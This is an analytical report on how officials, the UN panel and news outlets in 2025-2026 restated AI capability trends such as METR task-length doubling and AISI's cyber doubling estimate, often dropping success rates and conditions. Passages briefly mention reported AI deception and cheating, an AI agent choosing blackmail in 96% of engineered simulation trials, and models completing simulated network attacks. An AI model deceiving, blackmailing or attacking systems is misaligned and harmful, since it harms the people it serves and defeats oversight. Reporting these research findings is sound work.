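As in the earlier editions, the forewords contain no projections. Kanishka Narayan, who had told MPs in October that the government expected the upward trend in capabilities to continue, wrote of AI's "pace of progress" and of "rapidly accelerating scientific advancement", but did not say where capabilities would go next. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, wrote about fair access to AI and the lack of quantitative benchmarks for managing its risks. Only Bengio's foreword mentions the report's scenarios and forecasts, which he says his team added to help policymakers understand "the range of potential outcomes despite the uncertainty involved".

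*2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026), a press release, opens with the number of experts and countries involved and the summit in India where governments would discuss the findings. The opening paragraphs do not mention 2030. Two days later, the Office of the Chair reissued the release with changes, under the heading "update for completeness".

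The Australian government published a short summary, also called *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which keeps the executive summary's range almost word for word. It says that between now and 2030 AI "could slow or plateau, continue at current rates ...", but gives no reasons for any of the three. It concludes that the uncertainty highlights a further need for developers, researchers and policymakers to adopt appropriate risk management practices, although a few lines earlier it correctly notes that the report makes no specific policy recommendations. The closest statement in section 1.3 of the full report is that contingency planning across several scenarios is essential. The Australian version is milder and much less specific, since a department can adopt "appropriate" practices without planning for a plateau or for rapid acceleration.

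CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* says that future progress "could slow, plateau, or accelerate", but leaves out the possibility that it continues at current rates. It mentions "continued rapid progress" just before, but as a description of the past year. The omission matters because the safety report's projections assume steady continuation. Readers learn that progress may speed up or slow down, but not where the current trend leads if it holds.

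A brief from BISI, a UK think tank, under the heading *International AI Safety Report 2026*, states that AI systems "can now autonomously complete" software work that would take a human programmer several hours. The report supports this only at a 50% success rate, and only for tasks of just over two hours. At the 80% success rate it uses for projections, the report expects AI systems to complete tasks of several hours by 2027 if the trend continues. By leaving out the success rate, the brief presented as current a capability that the report projects for about a year and a half later. The brief did keep the restriction to software.

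Other coverage concentrated on present harms. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* and *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, from the legal blog Inside Privacy, both went through the report's categories of risk, from cyberattacks to unreliable answers. They follow the report's own arrangement, in which two of the three chapters cover risks and how to manage them, and the remarks on 2030 take up one paragraph of the executive summary.

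The Guardian's list of takeaways, *Deepfakes spreading and more AI companions* (2026), gives the most detailed retelling of the projection. It reports that AI "could" manage tasks of several hours by 2027 and of several days by 2030 if progress continues at the same rate, which keeps the report's condition, cautious verb and both dates. It also adds a caveat from a different part of the report, section 1.2, which states that, for now, "reliable automation of long or complex tasks remains infeasible".

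Between the two, the article adds: "This is the scenario under which AI becomes a real threat to jobs." Neither section 1.3 nor the executive summary makes that claim. The executive summary projects that AI will automate a wide range of cognitive tasks, but it also reports that economists disagree about the effect on jobs. Some think new jobs will make up for the losses, while others think widespread automation could significantly reduce employment and wages. The journalist's inference is reasonable, since an agent that can work alone for days is closer to doing a whole job than one that can work alone for half an hour. Bengio and colleagues come close to it when they write that agents cannot yet do the complex tasks and long-term planning needed to automate many jobs fully.

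The sentence nevertheless has two problems. It makes the threat depend on the trend continuing, although the report describes signs of falling demand for early-career workers in some exposed occupations, such as writing. It also overstates the case by going straight from what agents can do to what happens to workers. Section 1.3 warns that adoption often lags behind capability, sometimes by years. In healthcare, systems that match human diagnosis in research settings often need another three to five years for approval, integration and training. Even if agents could complete tasks lasting several days in 2030, employers in some sectors might not use them widely until much later.

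| Retelling | Kept | Changed or added |
|---|---|---|
| Executive summary | all three possible paths, with examples of what might cause a change | no task lengths or dates; investment missing as a cause of a slowdown |
| Australian government | all three paths | a need for "appropriate" risk management |
| CADE | uncertainty about progress to 2030 | steady progress missing from the possible paths |
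| BISI | the restriction to software | tasks of several hours as a present ability, with no success rate |
| The Guardian | the condition, "could", both dates and a warning about reliability | a threat to jobs |

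## The same trends in documents from the United States, the EU, the UN and others, 2025 to 2026

Officials outside the UK also used METR's doubling time. In January 2026 the US president's economists used it as an indicator of AI progress, and in July a new United Nations panel used it to project what AI agents would soon be able to do. Other officials argued, without citing the doubling time, that AI safety was urgent.

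### The White House economists

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), the White House Council of Economic Advisers asks whether AI will separate fast-growing countries from slow ones, as the Industrial Revolution did. The Council calls AI's future impact uncertain and concentrates on what it can measure now. One measure is task length, which it reports as "doubling every 7 months for the past 6 years", citing METR's post of March 2025.

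The economists don't extend that line to a future date, so their sentence doesn't need an "if". Just before it, they warn that the best agents struggle with long sequences of actions and cannot fully replace even a remote executive assistant. But they mention the 50% success rate and the restriction to software engineering only in a chart title.

The chart is also more up to date than the sentence, since it includes Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. Doubling every seven months from GPT-2's two seconds in February 2019 gives 1.7 hours by November 2025, but METR soon estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at more than five hours. The chart has a linear scale from zero to six hours, so every model before 2024 sits near the bottom and the latest ones rise steeply. Readers can see that growth was fast, but not whether the doubling time has changed.

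In the paper's introduction, the economists write that many of their metrics double every few months, and conclude that future AI "will likely be very different" from today's. They attach no condition to this forecast, though they also give no number or date. Later they concede that scaling laws are observed patterns and "could someday end", but they name nothing that might end the growth in task length.

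They report that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, citing the same Epoch AI page that Bengio and colleagues cited two weeks later for a fivefold rate.

The council's own trend is also relevant to its estimates of economic growth. The economists list nine studies, whose estimates of AI's effect on GDP range from about 1% to 45% or more. All but one assume that AI can only partly replace human labour, and the economists mostly leave out AI that could do every human task. Five of the nine studies look ten years ahead, while Kwa and colleagues' trend line reaches software tasks that take a person a working month, at 50% success, in about 2029. Such AI would still be far from able to do every human task, but the economists could have used the trend to ask how long the assumption of partial replacement is likely to hold.

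The economists were more careful with OpenAI's projection that its revenue would roughly double every year from 2026 to 2028. They attributed the projection to OpenAI, mentioned that others doubt it, and compared it with the past growth of companies such as Amazon, Google and Nvidia, none of which grew as fast from a similar size. They made no such comparison for task length, although the OECD's aircraft and DNA sequencing analogues show that one is possible.

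AI News, a trade publication, reported that the length of tasks AI can complete "has doubled every seven months for six years". It kept the time period and attributed the claim to the paper, but the sentence omits the success rate and the restriction to software. A journalist who read the council's text but not the chart would have seen neither. Nextgov's *Trump policies are helping ensure the US leads in global AI revolution* (2026) quoted the economists on AI's "potential to significantly increase the GDP" of countries that adopt it.

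### The UN panel's "soon"

In 2025 the UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, to assess AI for all its member states. Its co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The panel wrote its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) in about a month and a half and published it on 1 July 2026. A full report is due in 2027.

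The executive summary contains a projection that properly states its condition, its scope and its reliance on a single study. The panel writes that "one study" found the length of "certain software tasks" doubling every four to seven months. "If this rate of improvement continues", it adds, AI agents will soon complete tasks that take human programmers days or weeks.

But the panel leaves out the success threshold and does not say when "soon" is. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. If horizons double every four to seven months, the 50% horizon will reach a 40-hour working week between September 2026 and February 2027. If the 80% horizon is five times shorter, it will reach 40 hours between mid-2027 and mid-2028. A labour ministry would prepare differently for these two periods, and "soon" could mean either.

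The range of four to seven months almost certainly combines two periods, though it looks like a margin of error. The panel's chart, adapted from Epoch AI, shows METR's time horizons doubling every 6.6 months before October 2024 and every 4.6 months since. If "this rate" means the current one, the projection should use 4.6 months, and a planner who took the middle of the range would underestimate the pace of progress. Rounding both numbers outwards also exaggerates the uncertainty. After five years, projections at 4.6 and 6.6 months differ about 15-fold, while those at four and seven differ 86-fold. The chart's highest mark is four hours, so it gives little idea of where the frontier stood by July.

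The panel is inconsistent about whether progress is speeding up. The executive summary describes progress as accelerating "in some areas", a later section describes it as "potentially accelerating", and another says without qualification that measurements show acceleration. The chart shows acceleration on two measures, task length and Epoch's index, which has risen by 15.3 points a year since April 2024, up from 8.1 before. The weaker wording still seems right for task length, because METR has few human timings for long tasks.

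The panel discusses what could break the trend in a separate section on AI science, where it writes that a "double shortage" of energy and high-quality data hampers steady progress. It does not mention investors, although the safety report that Bengio chaired treats future investment as a major uncertainty. A chart in the same section shows five large technology companies' annual capital spending rising to a projected $770 billion in 2026, while the leading AI companies' revenue runs at about $73 billion a year. The panel presents the revenue as a sign of strong demand. Much of the spending serves other business, but the gap is also a reason to ask how long investors will keep paying for growth.

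That section ends with a list of "possible" trajectories, which places self-improving agents and "exponential acceleration" in the long term, with no dates. The summary box at the start of the section leaves out "possible" and describes the field as advancing towards self-improving systems, so something closer to a scenario becomes a forecast.

### How the UN's projection travelled

The United Nations (2026) press release on the report gives no doubling time. In *AI explained*, Dickinson (2026) wrote on the UN's news site that "the complexity of tasks these systems can complete" had been doubling every few months. The article leaves out that the finding is limited to software and comes from a single study. It also omits the condition that current trends continue, though Dickinson makes no projection that would need it. The UN's regional information centre republished the article.

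The word "complexity" probably comes from the report itself. The panel's executive summary correctly refers to length, but the caption to its chart says that METR's benchmark measures "the complexity" of tasks. Reuters' *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* (2026) used the same word, saying that AI's "task complexity is doubling every four to seven months, potentially allowing" systems to do work that takes humans days or weeks. Reuters replaced the condition with "potentially" and programmers with humans in general, so the projection now seems to cover any kind of work. But Reuters also reported that shortages of energy and data might constrain growth, a warning that the panel's executive summary omits.

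eWeek's *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’* kept "length" and added "roughly", but it also dropped the restriction to software. It wrote that the trend "could eventually" make AI useful for scientific discovery, administrative work and software development. "Eventually" is a long way from the panel's "soon". The panel also described AI as already useful in science and software, so here the retelling understated the original.

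By contrast, Ressa told reporters at the launch, "The pace is not slowing. It is accelerating," according to an unofficial automatic transcript published by the United Nations. As evidence she cited Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions on which the top score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. Two scores can show fast progress, but showing that it sped up takes at least three. She also said that the panel's figures ran only to May and already felt old, a caveat missing from the news reports.

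### Urgency without a doubling time

Two other documents from mid-2026 don't use the trend in task length. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) is a research agenda published in July by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its executive summary bases its argument on money and harm. It reports that revenue from the most advanced models had grown by over 400% in a year, or more than fivefold, and that AI investment was "on track to" exceed the GDP of one of the world's 30 largest economies that year. "On track to" extrapolates from part of a year to the whole of it and leaves the condition implicit. This is less risky than a projection to 2030, because companies announce most of their spending plans in advance. The summary gives no task length and no date for future capabilities, and it doesn't need them, because the case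 for funding safety research rests on problems that already exist.

In his speech *AI Safety Forum*, Andrew Charlton, Australia's assistant minister for science, technology and the digital economy, cites the International AI Safety Report for early signs of deception and cheating in advanced models. He does not use its projections, although his department's summary of *International AI Safety Report 2026* had included the three possible paths to 2030. His only statement about timing is that the window to get ahead of the technology "will not stay open forever".

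Charlton was also careful about the scope of an alarming result. He told the audience that an AI agent chose blackmail in 96% of trials, but added that researchers had deliberately engineered the simulation and that nobody had observed such behaviour in the real world. This caveat supported his argument that testing catches such failures early, and ministers seem more likely to keep caveats that help their case.

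### What happens to a trend in a law

Legislators who want to act on a trend usually have to turn it into a threshold or a statement of fact, and the EU chose a threshold. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", which bring extra duties. By September 2025 the largest training run had probably used about 50 times that much compute. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, a developer in 2026 could match a model trained at the threshold in 2023 with about 4 × 10²³ FLOP.

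A fixed threshold therefore relies on an unstated projection that the same number will keep separating the most capable models from the rest. The AI Act doesn't include the phrase "if current trends continue", but it requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, and it mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. This requirement can serve the same purpose as a stated condition, but only if the Commission amends the threshold in time.

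US bills often open with findings, the facts legislators say they rely on. If Congress copied the Council of Economic Advisers' sentence on task length into a bill, "the past 6 years" would soon become ambiguous, because an official reading the law in 2029 might count back from 2029. The UN panel's sentence depends on a trend continuing, which nobody can establish as a fact, so a drafter would be tempted to remove the condition and write that task length "doubles every four to seven months". That finding would have no end date and would stay in the law until Congress amended it.

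Findings do not usually impose duties, but officials and courts use them to interpret the rest of a law. If an agency had emergency powers to deal with rapid progress in AI, an undated doubling time could help justify using them years after progress had slowed. It could also make officials complacent if progress had sped up. Such a finding can go out of date quickly. METR's January 2026 revision cut its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth.

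A safer finding would describe the trend in the past tense. For example, it could state that, according to METR's measurements, the length of software tasks that leading models complete half the time doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. That would remain an accurate record of the measurements even if the trend later changed.

### Whether the kind of document matters

| Document | Kind | Trend carried forward | Condition | Break risks |
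|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Economic Advisers | economic paper | none with a number | none | scaling laws "could someday end" |
| UN panel | scientific assessment | task length, to "soon" | "if this rate of improvement continues" | energy and data, in a later section |
| Singapore Consensus, executive summary | research agenda | investment, to the end of the year | implicit in "on track to" | none |
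| Charlton | ministerial speech | none | not needed | none |
| EU AI Act | statute | training compute, implicitly | a duty to amend the threshold | better algorithms and hardware |

The UN scientific panel and the safety report of February 2026 kept the condition best. Five documents, one of each kind, are too few to show that scientific panels are more careful than economists, ministers or legislators, and only the UN panel projected task length at all. Bengio led both the UN panel and the safety report, which may be why both kept the condition. He also sat on the steering committee for the Singapore Consensus.

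Bengio's words at the UN launch suggest that the setting also matters. The report he co-chaired has an explicit "if". Speaking to reporters, he said AI progress had been doubling every few months "according to some metrics", and when discussing inequality he qualified the growth of capabilities with "if they continue". But the UN's press office issued a quotation in his name that takes this growth for granted, warning of what might happen "as capabilities continue to increase". Reuters quoted that version.

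## "Doubling every four months": UK ministers, April to July 2026

On 15 April 2026 two UK ministers told business leaders that the capabilities of the most advanced AI models were doubling every four months, and credited the figure to AISI. In February AISI had estimated internally that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. It did not publish that estimate and its limits until May, so for at least three weeks the public could not check the ministers' claim against them.

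### What AISI had estimated

The AI Security Institute explained the estimate in the May post. As in the Trends Report, it calculated time horizons for cyber tasks, here the self-contained exercises in its "narrow" suite. It then fitted an exponential curve to the 80% horizons of the best models at each date. Those horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, when the first "reasoning" models appeared. These models work through a problem at length before they answer. AISI's November 2025 estimate had been eight months.

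AISI allowed every model 2.5 million tokens per task. The cap keeps results comparable over time but lowers them. Without it, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. In its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens, and it expects that models would do better with even more. Recent models gain the most from extra tokens, so a trend measured without the cap would probably be steeper.

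As an example of how to read its results, AISI estimates that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, given 2.5 million tokens per task in AISI's own test setup, would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in the suite. The ministers' letter included none of these qualifications.

The doubling time is less certain than one decimal place suggests. The longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more, so a different six could have moved the estimates for the best models up or down. AISI timed human experts on a little over a third of the tasks, with few timings for the six longest, and relied on expert estimates for the rest. The curve also rests on few models. When AISI left out one model at a time, the doubling time ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months, so no single model produces the trend. That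 test doesn't cover errors in the task lengths, so the real uncertainty is probably wider.

The suite then proved too easy for two new models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April and available only to selected organisations, solved all six long tasks on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released later that month, solved five of the six on every attempt, and the sixth too once AISI removed the cap. Evaluators need tasks that a model starts to fail in order to find its horizon, and these two hardly failed, so AISI could tell that both were well above the trend but not how far above.

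The table shows how much growth each of these estimates implies, next to the ministers' figure.

| Doubling time | Source | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | AISI, November 2025 | 2.8x | 8x |
| 5.0 months | AISI, slowest result with one model left out | 5.3x | 28x |
| 4.7 months | AISI, February 2026 | 5.9x | 34x |
| 4.1 months | AISI, fastest result with one model left out | 7.6x | 58x |
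| 4 months | ministers, April 2026 | 8x | 64x |

AISI's figure of 4.7 months rounds to five. A doubling time of four months is just outside the range AISI found by leaving models out, and over two years it implies almost twice as much growth as 4.7 months does.

### The letter of 15 April

Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, and Dan Jarvis, the security minister, signed the letter. In *AI cyber threats*, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) wrote that recent tests showed "AI cyber capabilities" accelerating faster than expected. In the next sentence they omitted "cyber", citing AISI's assessment that "frontier model capabilities are doubling every 4 months, compared to every 8 months previously".

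Readers can work out from the whole paragraph that the figure probably concerns cyber, but not from the sentence with the number alone. That sentence also omits "roughly", the success threshold and any mention of tests. Its term "capabilities", like the safety report's "complexity", has no unit in which a doubling could be measured.

AISI's two estimates cover different periods, so the comparison with eight months doesn't establish that progress had recently become twice as fast. The Trends Report's estimate covers the rise in cyber horizons from early 2023 to mid-2025, while the February estimate starts in late 2024. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, also found a shorter doubling time when it started from a later date. It applied METR's method to offensive cyber tasks with the help of ten security professionals. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling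 every six months, safety researchers find*, the horizon at a 50% success rate had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. The first doubling time is 1.7 times the second, the same ratio as between AISI's eight months and its 4.7. Growth did get faster, and AISI calls the change an acceleration, but much of it may date from late 2024, when the reasoning models arrived, rather than from the winter between AISI's two estimates.

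Kendall and Jarvis also linked the figure to Mythos by introducing it with the results of "recent tests", including AISI's evaluation of that model. AISI's February estimate predates Mythos, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published just before the letter, contains no doubling time. A business leader looking for the source of the four-month figure would have found only AISI's published estimate of eight months. On 22 April officials added a list of recommended steps to the letter's web page but gave no source for the figure.

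The ministers made no numerical projection, but they wrote that "the trajectory is clear", which is a claim about the future. They said it was therefore vital to be prepared for capabilities to "rapidly increase over the next year", which, read strictly, is advice about planning rather than a prediction. In its May post, AISI said its evidence could not show how the pace of progress would evolve.

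### "Extrapolate this trend"

On 28 April, in a speech at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, Kendall said that "AI model capabilities" were doubling every four months, down from every eight (Kendall 2026, *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*). She did not name AISI as the source, and nothing around the figure limited it to cyber. She then asked her audience to "extrapolate this trend", and said that by the end of 2027 AI would be able to do in hours what takes software engineers weeks.

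"Extrapolate this trend and" means much the same as "if this trend continues", so this is a conditional projection as defined above. Kendall's speech included a condition, which the letter lacked, and a date. However, she applied a trend that AISI had measured on cyber tasks to software engineering.

The table shows what the projection would require by extending three starting points to December 2027 at three doubling times. The first is AISI's example of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. The other two start from METR's estimate of 12 hours at 50% success for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The starting point for the 80% row is a fifth of that estimate, on the assumption that the model matches the typical ratio Kwa and colleagues found for earlier models.

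| Starting point | Doubling every 8 months | Every 4.7 months | Every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks, 80% success | 2.8 hours | 14 hours | 29 hours |
| Software tasks, 80% success | 16 hours | 62 hours | 109 hours |
| Software tasks, 50% success | 81 hours | 308 hours | 543 hours |

If "weeks" means at least two 40-hour weeks, software tasks at 50% success reach that length at any of the three doubling rates. At 80% success they reach it only with the ministers' four-month doubling time, because AISI's 4.7 months gives about a week and a half. The cyber tasks AISI measured do not reach it at all from this starting point. Kendall's projection is easier to defend with METR's software data than with the AISI trend she told people to extrapolate, and whether it holds depends on a success rate she did not mention.

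The cyber row may be too pessimistic, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 was soon overtaken. If Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of 12 hours in April 2026, the length of AISI's longest task, then even a doubling time of eight months would put the horizon at 68 hours twenty months later, and 4.7 months would put it at about 230. But the 12 hours is a guess, because AISI could not measure a horizon for Mythos. The projection also goes far beyond the suite, since two working weeks is nearly seven times as long as its longest task.

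The words "in hours" are not based on time horizons, which measure tasks by how long they take humans. AI could plausibly be that quick, but the doubling time doesn't measure how fast it works.

### May to July: a caveat returns

AISI's post publicly sets out the 80% threshold, the token cap, the narrowness of the tasks and the sources of error. It does not mention the letter or the four-month figure. Its caveats do not cover what might break the trend or whether experts disagree about it. The post says its fitted curve is not a prediction. Its one conditional statement, that AI cyber capabilities will remain a fast-moving target if the current rate "persists (or accelerates)", contains no number.

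The first ministerial publicity after the post was more careful than the letter. On 25 May Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, signed an agreement in Canberra between the British and Australian AI institutes. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's announcement, *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, claimed that AI cybersecurity capabilities were advancing "faster than ever before". It limited the claim to cybersecurity and gave no rate, but left out AISI's doubt about whether the two new models marked a lasting change of pace or a single jump.

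On 9 June, in *Liz Kendall's speech to London Tech Week*, Kendall repeated her line that AI had progressed in seven years from toddlers' tasks to "PhD level intelligence". This time she said that "some model capabilities" were doubling every four months, and she dropped the comparison with eight months and the invitation to extrapolate. The word "some" restores part of the claim's scope, but a listener still could not tell which capabilities she meant. She kept the four-month figure, although AISI had by then published a figure of 4.7 months.

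In this form the claim is close to a result AISI had published in a footnote to its post. AISI calculated a doubling time from METR's software results at an 80% success rate, starting with OpenAI's o1-preview in late 2024. The result was 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and four months with it. If "some model capabilities" means software tasks, Kendall's June sentence is about right. It is not clear whether she or her speechwriters had the footnote in mind.

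In July, Kendall switched to a different trend. In *24 Months*, an essay on the website of the government's Sovereign AI fund, she gives no doubling time for capabilities. She writes that the compute used to train the leading models "has grown four to five times every year for over a decade". This describes past growth and matches the range in the title of the Epoch AI page that Bengio's team cited. At that pace, compute would grow 16-fold to 25-fold over her 24 months, but she does not calculate this or give any other figure for the future.

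Kendall omits the caveats when she builds on the figure. She links "more compute, more data, better models, more capabilities" as though each led to the next, but OpenAI's GPT-5 is a counterexample, since it took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Her essay mentions nothing that could break the trend, although the safety report of February 2026 had named several possibilities, above all that investors might stop paying. She writes that the models now in training "are going to get very effective, very fast", without giving a probability.

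Kendall attributes this view to researchers at the best labs and experts at AISI, who "all agree" that AI is in "the steep part of the innovation S-curve". Ministers had told the Lords in the winter that there was considerable debate about the path of AI. Everyone Kendall spoke to may have agreed that progress was fast, but AISI's staff had written two months earlier that they didn't know how the pace would evolve.

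The S-curve is an odd image for Kendall's argument because an S-curve flattens, which she doesn't mention. In the standard mathematical version, the curve is steepest halfway up, where the growth rate has fallen to half its early value and the total can only double once more. If compute still grows four- or fivefold a year, as she says, it has not reached the steep part. She probably meant only that change is fast.

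| Date | Version | What grows | Rate | About the future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February, published in May | AISI | length of narrow cyber tasks, 80% success, capped tokens | doubles every 4.7 months | "not a future prediction" |
| 15 April | open letter | "frontier model capabilities" | doubles every 4 months | prepare for a rapid increase within a year |
| 28 April | RUSI speech | "AI model capabilities" | doubles every 4 months | weeks of software work in hours by the end of 2027, if the trend holds |
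| 26 May | department's press release | AI cybersecurity capabilities | none | none |
| 9 June | London Tech Week speech | "some model capabilities" | doubles every four months | none |
| July | *24 Months* | training compute | four to five times a year | models "very effective, very fast" |

### Coverage of the letter and coverage of the post

The letter gave journalists no caveats to pass on. Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government* reported that, "according to the AISI", frontier model capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months in the recent past. The article quoted the ministers' line about the clear trajectory but left out their sentence on "AI cyber capabilities", which would have shown readers that the figure referred to cyber capabilities.

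The technology trade body techUK passed the letter on to its members with a summary, *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*, which attributed the four-month figure to "AISI's latest report". No such report was public. techUK must have assumed that a figure credited to a testing body came from something that body had published, which is usually true.

Eastern Eye's *3 steps businesses must take to avoid AI cyberattacks* reported that "frontier AI cyber capabilities" were doubling "roughly every four months". The words "cyber" and "roughly" make this closer to AISI's estimate than the ministers' wording. The journalist may have taken "cyber" from the letter's previous sentence and added "roughly" out of caution. But the letter did not mention the length of tasks, so a journalist could not have restored that detail from the letter alone.

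The journalists who covered AISI's post in May reported much more of its detail. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* gave the 4.7-month doubling time with the 80% threshold and the token limit, explained why the suite could no longer measure the best models, and ended with AISI's list of what the evidence does not show. Its one error was to credit METR with the 4.2-month figure, which AISI had calculated from METR's results.

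CyberScoop's *Researchers say AI just broke every benchmark for autonomous cyber capability* rounded 4.7 up to "approximately every five months", whereas the ministers rounded it down to four. The article reported how few models and human timings AISI had, and that leaving out any one model changed the result by less than a month. The headline has none of this restraint. It refers to "every benchmark", but AISI's staff had written about one suite of tasks and two cyber ranges, and Palo Alto Networks, the security company whose findings the article also covers, had reported on flaws in its own products.

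ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* keeps the 80% threshold, the token cap and the limited scope of the tasks, but attaches the doubling time to the wrong models. It states that "newer models" had doubled the length of tasks they could complete in just 4.7 months. AISI had measured the 4.7 months before Mythos and GPT-5.5, and reported that those two had done better than that. A few lines later, the article quotes AISI's own sentences, which readers could use to correct the mistake.

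The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* kept the caveat that it was unclear whether the jump was a new trend. It also reported that AISI had revised its estimate upwards twice in a few months, but AISI revised it only once, from eight months to 4.7 months, and then declined to give another figure.

| Coverage | Doubling time | Limited to cyber | Success threshold | Doubt about the future |
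|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter: Computer Weekly | four months | no | none | none |
| Letter: techUK | 4 months | no | none | none |
| Letter: Eastern Eye | "roughly every four months" | yes | none | none |
| Post: Help Net Security | 4.7 months | yes | 80% | yes |
| Post: CyberScoop | "approximately every five months" | yes | 80% | yes |
| Post: ITPro | 4.7 months, for the wrong models | yes | 80% | yes |

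The three outlets in the lower half write for security professionals, who are more likely to want the details. That explains part of the difference, but Computer Weekly also writes for specialists, and its article on the letter has none of the caveats.

### The best case for the ministers

Kendall and Jarvis had good reasons to sound urgent. The AI Security Institute (AISI) had just tested Mythos Preview and found that it solved 73% of expert-level cyber tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI thinks would take a person 20 hours. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. Within weeks, AISI had a newer version that finished the attack in six of ten attempts and also completed a second cyber range,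 which no earlier model had done. In a later post, AISI counted the April results of Mythos and GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps in cyber capability it had observed.

An independent analysis supports this. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval: 1 to 5 months).

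These leads allow a rough check on the four-month figure. About 18 months passed between late 2024 and April 2026, which is 3.8 doublings at AISI's rate of one every 4.7 months. A model seven months ahead of that trend is where the trend would have been after 25 months, or 5.3 doublings. Fitting 5.3 doublings into 18 months gives one every 3.4 months. The same calculation for a model three months ahead gives almost exactly four months. The check treats Epoch's index and AISI's time horizon as if they moved together, and it uses only the first and last models. A fit to all the models would change the estimate less. Adding Mythos to METR's data shortened AISI's estimate only from 4.2 months to four, and a proportional change would shorten 4.7 months to about 4.5.

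So "every four months" might well describe the pace up to April 2026 more accurately than 4.7 months does, but it is a weaker description of what AISI had assessed. AISI had results for both models when it wrote its post, and it chose to call them a possible isolated break and not to publish a faster rate. It may have given ministers a newer estimate in private. If so, the letter reported that estimate faithfully, but the public still can't know what it measured.

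The evidence does not support the wider claim about "frontier model capabilities". In the OECD's February paper, doubling times in different fields differed by a factor of up to eight. Progress was uneven even within cyber. Epoch AI found clear evidence that Mythos was much better at writing code to exploit known weaknesses, but could not tell how much better it was at finding weaknesses. Serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The rise may reflect more spending on searches, since Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search their software. When Mythos examined curl, which is widely used and heavily audited, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Kendall and Jarvis's letter described finding and exploiting weaknesses together as new abilities.

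The ministers can also argue that understating the pace is harmful. Until the letter, the official public figure was eight months, and a company planning on it would have expected less than half of the yearly growth in cyber horizons that AISI privately estimated. Dangerous abilities also spread to models that anyone can download and run. AISI found that the best of these open-weight models trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months on its cyber tests. At that lag, abilities that only selected organisations had in April would be available to everyone between August and November. The lag might be longer for Mythos, because AISI measured it against models from before the jump. Even so, if ministers wait for AISI to settle whether the jump is a trend, they may warn companies too late.

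The strongest point in the letter's favour is that Kendall and Jarvis asked for so little. They wanted boards to discuss cyber risk, companies to get a basic security certificate called Cyber Essentials, and everyone to sign up for free warnings from the National Cyber Security Centre. They wrote that they would recommend the same measures against ordinary attacks, and AISI gave much the same advice in its evaluation of Mythos. If the four-month doubling time turned out to be wrong, a company that had followed the advice would have lost very little, while one that ignored a correct warning could lose its data.

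But if the advice is right at any doubling time, the doubling time was there to persuade, and an accurate one would have persuaded just as well. The ministers could have written "AISI estimates that the cyber tasks AI can complete are doubling in length about every five months", which is shorter than the sentence they signed. They could also have left the figure out. A week after the letter, the Cabinet Office's *Call to action for AI companies to work with UK Government* made a similar case for the same kind of precautions without it. Its main statistic was that the number of nationally significant incidents handled by the National Cyber Security Centre had more than doubled in 2025, which is a count of past events and required no extrapolation.

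In her RUSI speech, Kendall used the four-month doubling to introduce the case for "AI sovereignty", including a £500 million fund for British AI companies and a plan for British AI chips, and she went on to reject calls to pause AI. These are much bigger decisions than whether to change a password, so it matters a good deal whether the doubling applies to AI in general or to a suite of cyber tasks. An investor in chips, for example, would want to know how fast demand for AI is growing, and the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete is weak evidence of that.

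The ministers' letter left out a caveat that would have strengthened their argument. AISI had warned in its evaluation that its ranges had no active defenders and did not penalise a model for setting off alarms, so it could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system. It had shown that the model could break into small, poorly defended systems once it had access to the network. That finding gives a company deciding whether to spend money on basic defences a better reason to act than a doubling time does.

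## How the projections compared with results by late 2026

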